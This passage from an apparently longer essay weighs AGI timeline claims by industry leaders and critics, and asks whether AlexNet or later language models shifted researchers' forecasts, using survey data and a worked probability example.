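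The same article quotes Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, saying in 2026 that the field was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. He expected AGI within a couple of years, though in a "jagged" form, excellent at some tasks and poor at others. He based this partly on new models, which he said had gone from doing about 20 percent of a person's tasks to about 80 percent. He also said that better initial training made every later stage of development easier. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. By October of that year, about one in five of Cybernews's respondents thought it had arrived.

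Brockman and Amodei run companies that need investors to believe something like this, and Marcus has to defend his long public record as a critic. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in a technology they assess. Most of the people journalists quote in this debate have such a stake.

The 2025 report listed specific limits that doubters could cite. According to The Decoder's summary, the systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, lacked a structured memory for events, and had gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. These points describe the systems of 2024 and early 2025, and some remain more accurate than others.

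The claim about planning has probably held up worst. Brockman described a physicist who gave an OpenAI model a problem he had been working on for some time and had a solution 12 hours later. This is one anecdote from the company's president, and it doesn't show how often such attempts fail. But if it is accurate, the model did something no one would have expected from the 2025 list.

Standard vision networks still could not learn continuously in September 2026, when *VisionHOPE* treated this as a problem to solve. An attempt to fix a limit is decent evidence that the limit exists, but no evidence that it will last.

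The claims about causes and the physical world are harder to judge. AAAI's panel argued that a program cannot learn how to act just by reading text or watching video, because it never finds out what its own actions would have caused. Andrej Karpathy had suspected something similar in 2012, when he wondered whether a computer would need a body to understand a photograph. Success in physics or programming would not refute this, since neither requires handling objects. But the panel also wrote that there seemed to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied machines that match human performance, so this doubt, too, was about existing systems.

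New models also make the original question harder to settle. "Current approaches" meant something different in 2026 than in 2024, because companies had changed how they trained and ran their models as well as making them bigger. AAAI's report describes language models that use calculators, databases and formal planning programs, all symbolic tools. If such a system reached AGI, Brockman could credit deep learning, Marcus could credit the symbolic tools, and a respondent who had answered "unlikely" in 2025 could reasonably claim to have been right.

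### Who gets the credit for earlier dates

The surveys show no clear change in expected timing after 2012, so there was no measurable effect that could have lasted. The large change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, when the expected date of human-level AI became twelve or thirteen years earlier. Respondents from the conferences and journals added in 2023 held similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample probably explains little of that change.

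AlexNet could still deserve some of the credit for the change of opinion, because it helped bring money, researchers and graphics chips into deep learning, which later made large language models possible. In that case, it helped cause the change without being the evidence that persuaded anyone. But this link is less direct than it looks, because the transformer came out of translation research and reached vision only afterwards. Speech researchers had also adopted deep networks before AlexNet.

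The other route is that AlexNet made people readier to believe what they saw later. In the invented example from earlier, F was the claim that neural networks reach far and D the claim that human-level AI arrives by some date. AlexNet raised a researcher's confidence in F from 10 to 50 percent, but moved her P(D) only from 41 to 45 percent. Now suppose that language models convince her that if neural networks do reach far, they will get there quickly, so that P(D | F) rises from 50 to 80 percent, while P(D | not F) stays at 40. Her new estimate is

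0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 60 percent.

A colleague who had ignored AlexNet and still gave F 10 percent would have moved only from 41 to 44 percent. The first researcher's change of mind in 2012 barely changed her dates at the time, but ten years later it made her respond five times as strongly as the colleague.

This works only if people who had ignored AlexNet still doubted how far neural networks could go after seeing ChatGPT. If ChatGPT also raised the colleague's confidence in F to 50 percent, he would end up at 60 percent too, and AlexNet would have made no difference to either person's final estimate.

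The survey by Michael and colleagues hints at which is nearer the truth. In mid-2022, 57 percent of their respondents already regarded recent models as significant steps towards AGI, while the machine learning researchers surveyed by AI Impacts that summer still expected human-level AI around 2059. The two groups were different, but it looks as though many researchers already saw progress towards AGI while forecasts were still late, just before those forecasts moved earlier. AlexNet could therefore have prepared researchers for the change in forecasts, but so could the ten years of other successes they had seen by 2022.

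Better evidence would come from researchers who had recorded both beliefs before 2012, again around 2014 and again after ChatGPT. If AlexNet prepared people, those whose confidence in neural networks rose most by 2014 should have moved their dates most in 2023. If language models alone caused the 2023 change, the earlier rise should not predict how far people moved their dates. Comparing fields would give weaker evidence but would be easier. Vision researchers saw AlexNet's effect firsthand, so if it had brought dates forward directly, they should have given earlier dates in 2016 than otherwise similar researchers in other areas. AI Impacts asked at least some respondents that year which area they had worked in longest, so the raw answers might allow a rough check.

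Researchers could also say what changed their minds, although people are not always good judges of this. In ‘I was seriously wrong’, Croxton (November 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The article linked this to AI speeding up research and perhaps setting off a runaway loop. That argument depends on what AI systems could do in 2026 and does not depend on any claim about image recognition.
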